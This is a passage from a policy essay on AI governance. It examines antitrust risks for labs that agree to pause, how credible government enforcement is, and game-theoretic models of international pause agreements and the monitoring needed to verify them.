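Competing companies that agree to delay their products risk breaking American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work, but the Court would not accept the defence that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that agreed to pause because racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

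Antitrust scrutiny of safety agreements is justified because companies that meet to coordinate their safety measures can also agree to limit what they spend on them. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt.

Some forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Gan cites Justice Department guidance on joint research and standard-setting, under which qualifying projects get a "rule of reason" analysis that weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Shared safety tests would fit this guidance better than a joint decision to stop training. Companies can also generally lobby together for a law without violating antitrust rules, so rival labs may ask Congress to slow them all down even where they could not lawfully agree among themselves to slow down.

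Federal antitrust enforcers might choose not to sue. *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI. But he was praising a market where five labs kept overtaking one another, which a pause would interrupt. Even a formal letter from the Justice Department describes only its present intentions, and states and private companies could still sue. A narrow antitrust exemption from Congress would give labs firmer protection, particularly if it covered only publicly disclosed limits that a regulator had approved.

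### Whether the enforcer will follow through

A government's threats can be time-inconsistent too. Suppose it threatens to shut down any lab that trains a dangerous model without safeguards. If a leading national lab does so anyway, the country would lose jobs, tax revenue and perhaps a military advantage by shutting it down. The government may prefer to accept an apology and a new safety plan, and a lab that expects this has less reason to obey. The government in Kydland and Prescott's example had the same problem when it said it would not build dams and then built them.

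Fines are more credible than shutdowns because the government keeps the money and the lab keeps working. But the fines in current laws are small compared with what a lab might gain, and a government will be most reluctant to carry out the threats that are large enough to deter a lab.

In *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, Leshem and Tabbach (2012) asked when an enforcer should bind itself in advance. An environmental agency, for example, could promise to investigate every oil spill equally hard, or wait and match its effort to the size of the spill. The promise deters polluters, but the agency then spends more on investigations than the remaining spills justify. If it waits, polluters still have a reason to limit spills, because a larger spill will bring a more intense investigation. In the model, the agency does better under either approach than if both sides choose without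 seeing the other's choice.

If penalties are low, the agency does better to wait until it sees a spill before deciding how much to investigate, because promising more investigations would deter few polluters. It does better to commit in advance if the cost of additional investigation rises slowly. If it waited in that case, it would investigate much less in return for slightly smaller spills, and polluters would take advantage of this. By this reasoning, California would gain little from promising to inspect every lab equally while its fines stay at $1 million. A regulator with heavy penalties and cheap access to labs' records would gain more from such a promise.

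Leshem and Tabbach assume that catching an offender repairs some of the harm, as when a polluter pays for the clean-up. This gives an enforcer a reason to act even if it did not commit to doing so in advance. The assumption fits a regulator that can halt a dangerous training run partway through, but not one that arrives after a thief has copied the weights or a catastrophe has happened. The case for committing to enforcement in advance is therefore stronger for the worst risks.

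Governments have shown some reluctance to bind labs. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that tried to curb state AI laws (Crowell & Moring, *Executive order tries to thwart onerous AI state regulation*, 2025). In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override such laws (Crowell & Moring, *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws*, 2026). In Europe, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, less than a year before they were due to apply, but it did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. The proposed delay was due partly to missing technical standards, not only to reluctance.

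California's suit against OpenAI is evidence on the other side, because the state sued even though it had recently celebrated OpenAI's promise to stay there. Having several enforcers helps because a lab that has won over one government may still face another. A federal law that removed the states' powers would leave labs with only one government to persuade.

### Rigid rules and protected incumbents

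A strict law can lock in a mistake. If a statute had copied the unworkable sixfold safety margin from Anthropic's 2023 policy, then until the legislature changed it, labs would have had to keep producing forecasts they didn't believe. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations may also become outdated. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller models might become dangerous and require further legislation.

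A regulator could revise the technical details of the rules for every lab at the same time. It could then drop a useless test without giving any lab an advantage, whereas a lab that amends its own policy may be doing so to get ahead. Labs could still lobby together for weaker rules, so the regulator would need its own experts and a duty to publish its evidence.

Critics also suspect that large labs favour regulation because it burdens smaller competitors. Anthropic supported SB 53, for example, though that law exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. A speed limit could be harder on newcomers because it might preserve the labs' current ranking, and a lab in third place would have good reason to call that unfair.

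In Gan's model, fewer labs means a slower race. Two racing labs devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, with a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four devote 95%, with a probability of 81%. A rule that kept newcomers out might therefore reduce the danger while enriching the companies that asked for it. The figures assume that adding a lab does not by itself make research at a given speed more dangerous for the industry as a whole.

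### Rivals outside the jurisdiction

American law cannot slow a lab in China. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, so if the leader stops, the follower slows down as it catches up and takes 12 months to draw level. This gives the leader more time than its six-month lead suggests, but still a limited amount.

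Some domestic rules can increase the danger to the world. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a catastrophe more likely overall. A mandatory delay before labs use new models in research has the same effect. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. This is a serious objection to Amodei's proposed waiting period, though it depends on Gan's assumptions about how dangerous the follower is and how fast it advances.

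If both countries pause, each faces less danger without losing ground to the other, but each can also gain by advancing in secret. In Gan's model, an agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter this costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. The agreement becomes harder to sustain as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips and a follower that cheated could catch up sooner. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months instead of 12 to reach the level at which the leader paused, leaving the leader less time to discover the breach and respond.

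| Terms of the agreement | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

These dates depend on assumed values for what each country gains from cooperating and are not forecasts. They suggest that a long pause needs better terms than a short one. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, with inspectors counting chips, auditing data centres and confining large training runs to approved sites. Limiting the purchase of new chips during the pause should also help, because growth in computing power shortens the time to respond.

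A country that lets foreigners inspect its data centres may reveal military secrets. So far the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not let either country check whether the other was secretly training a new model.
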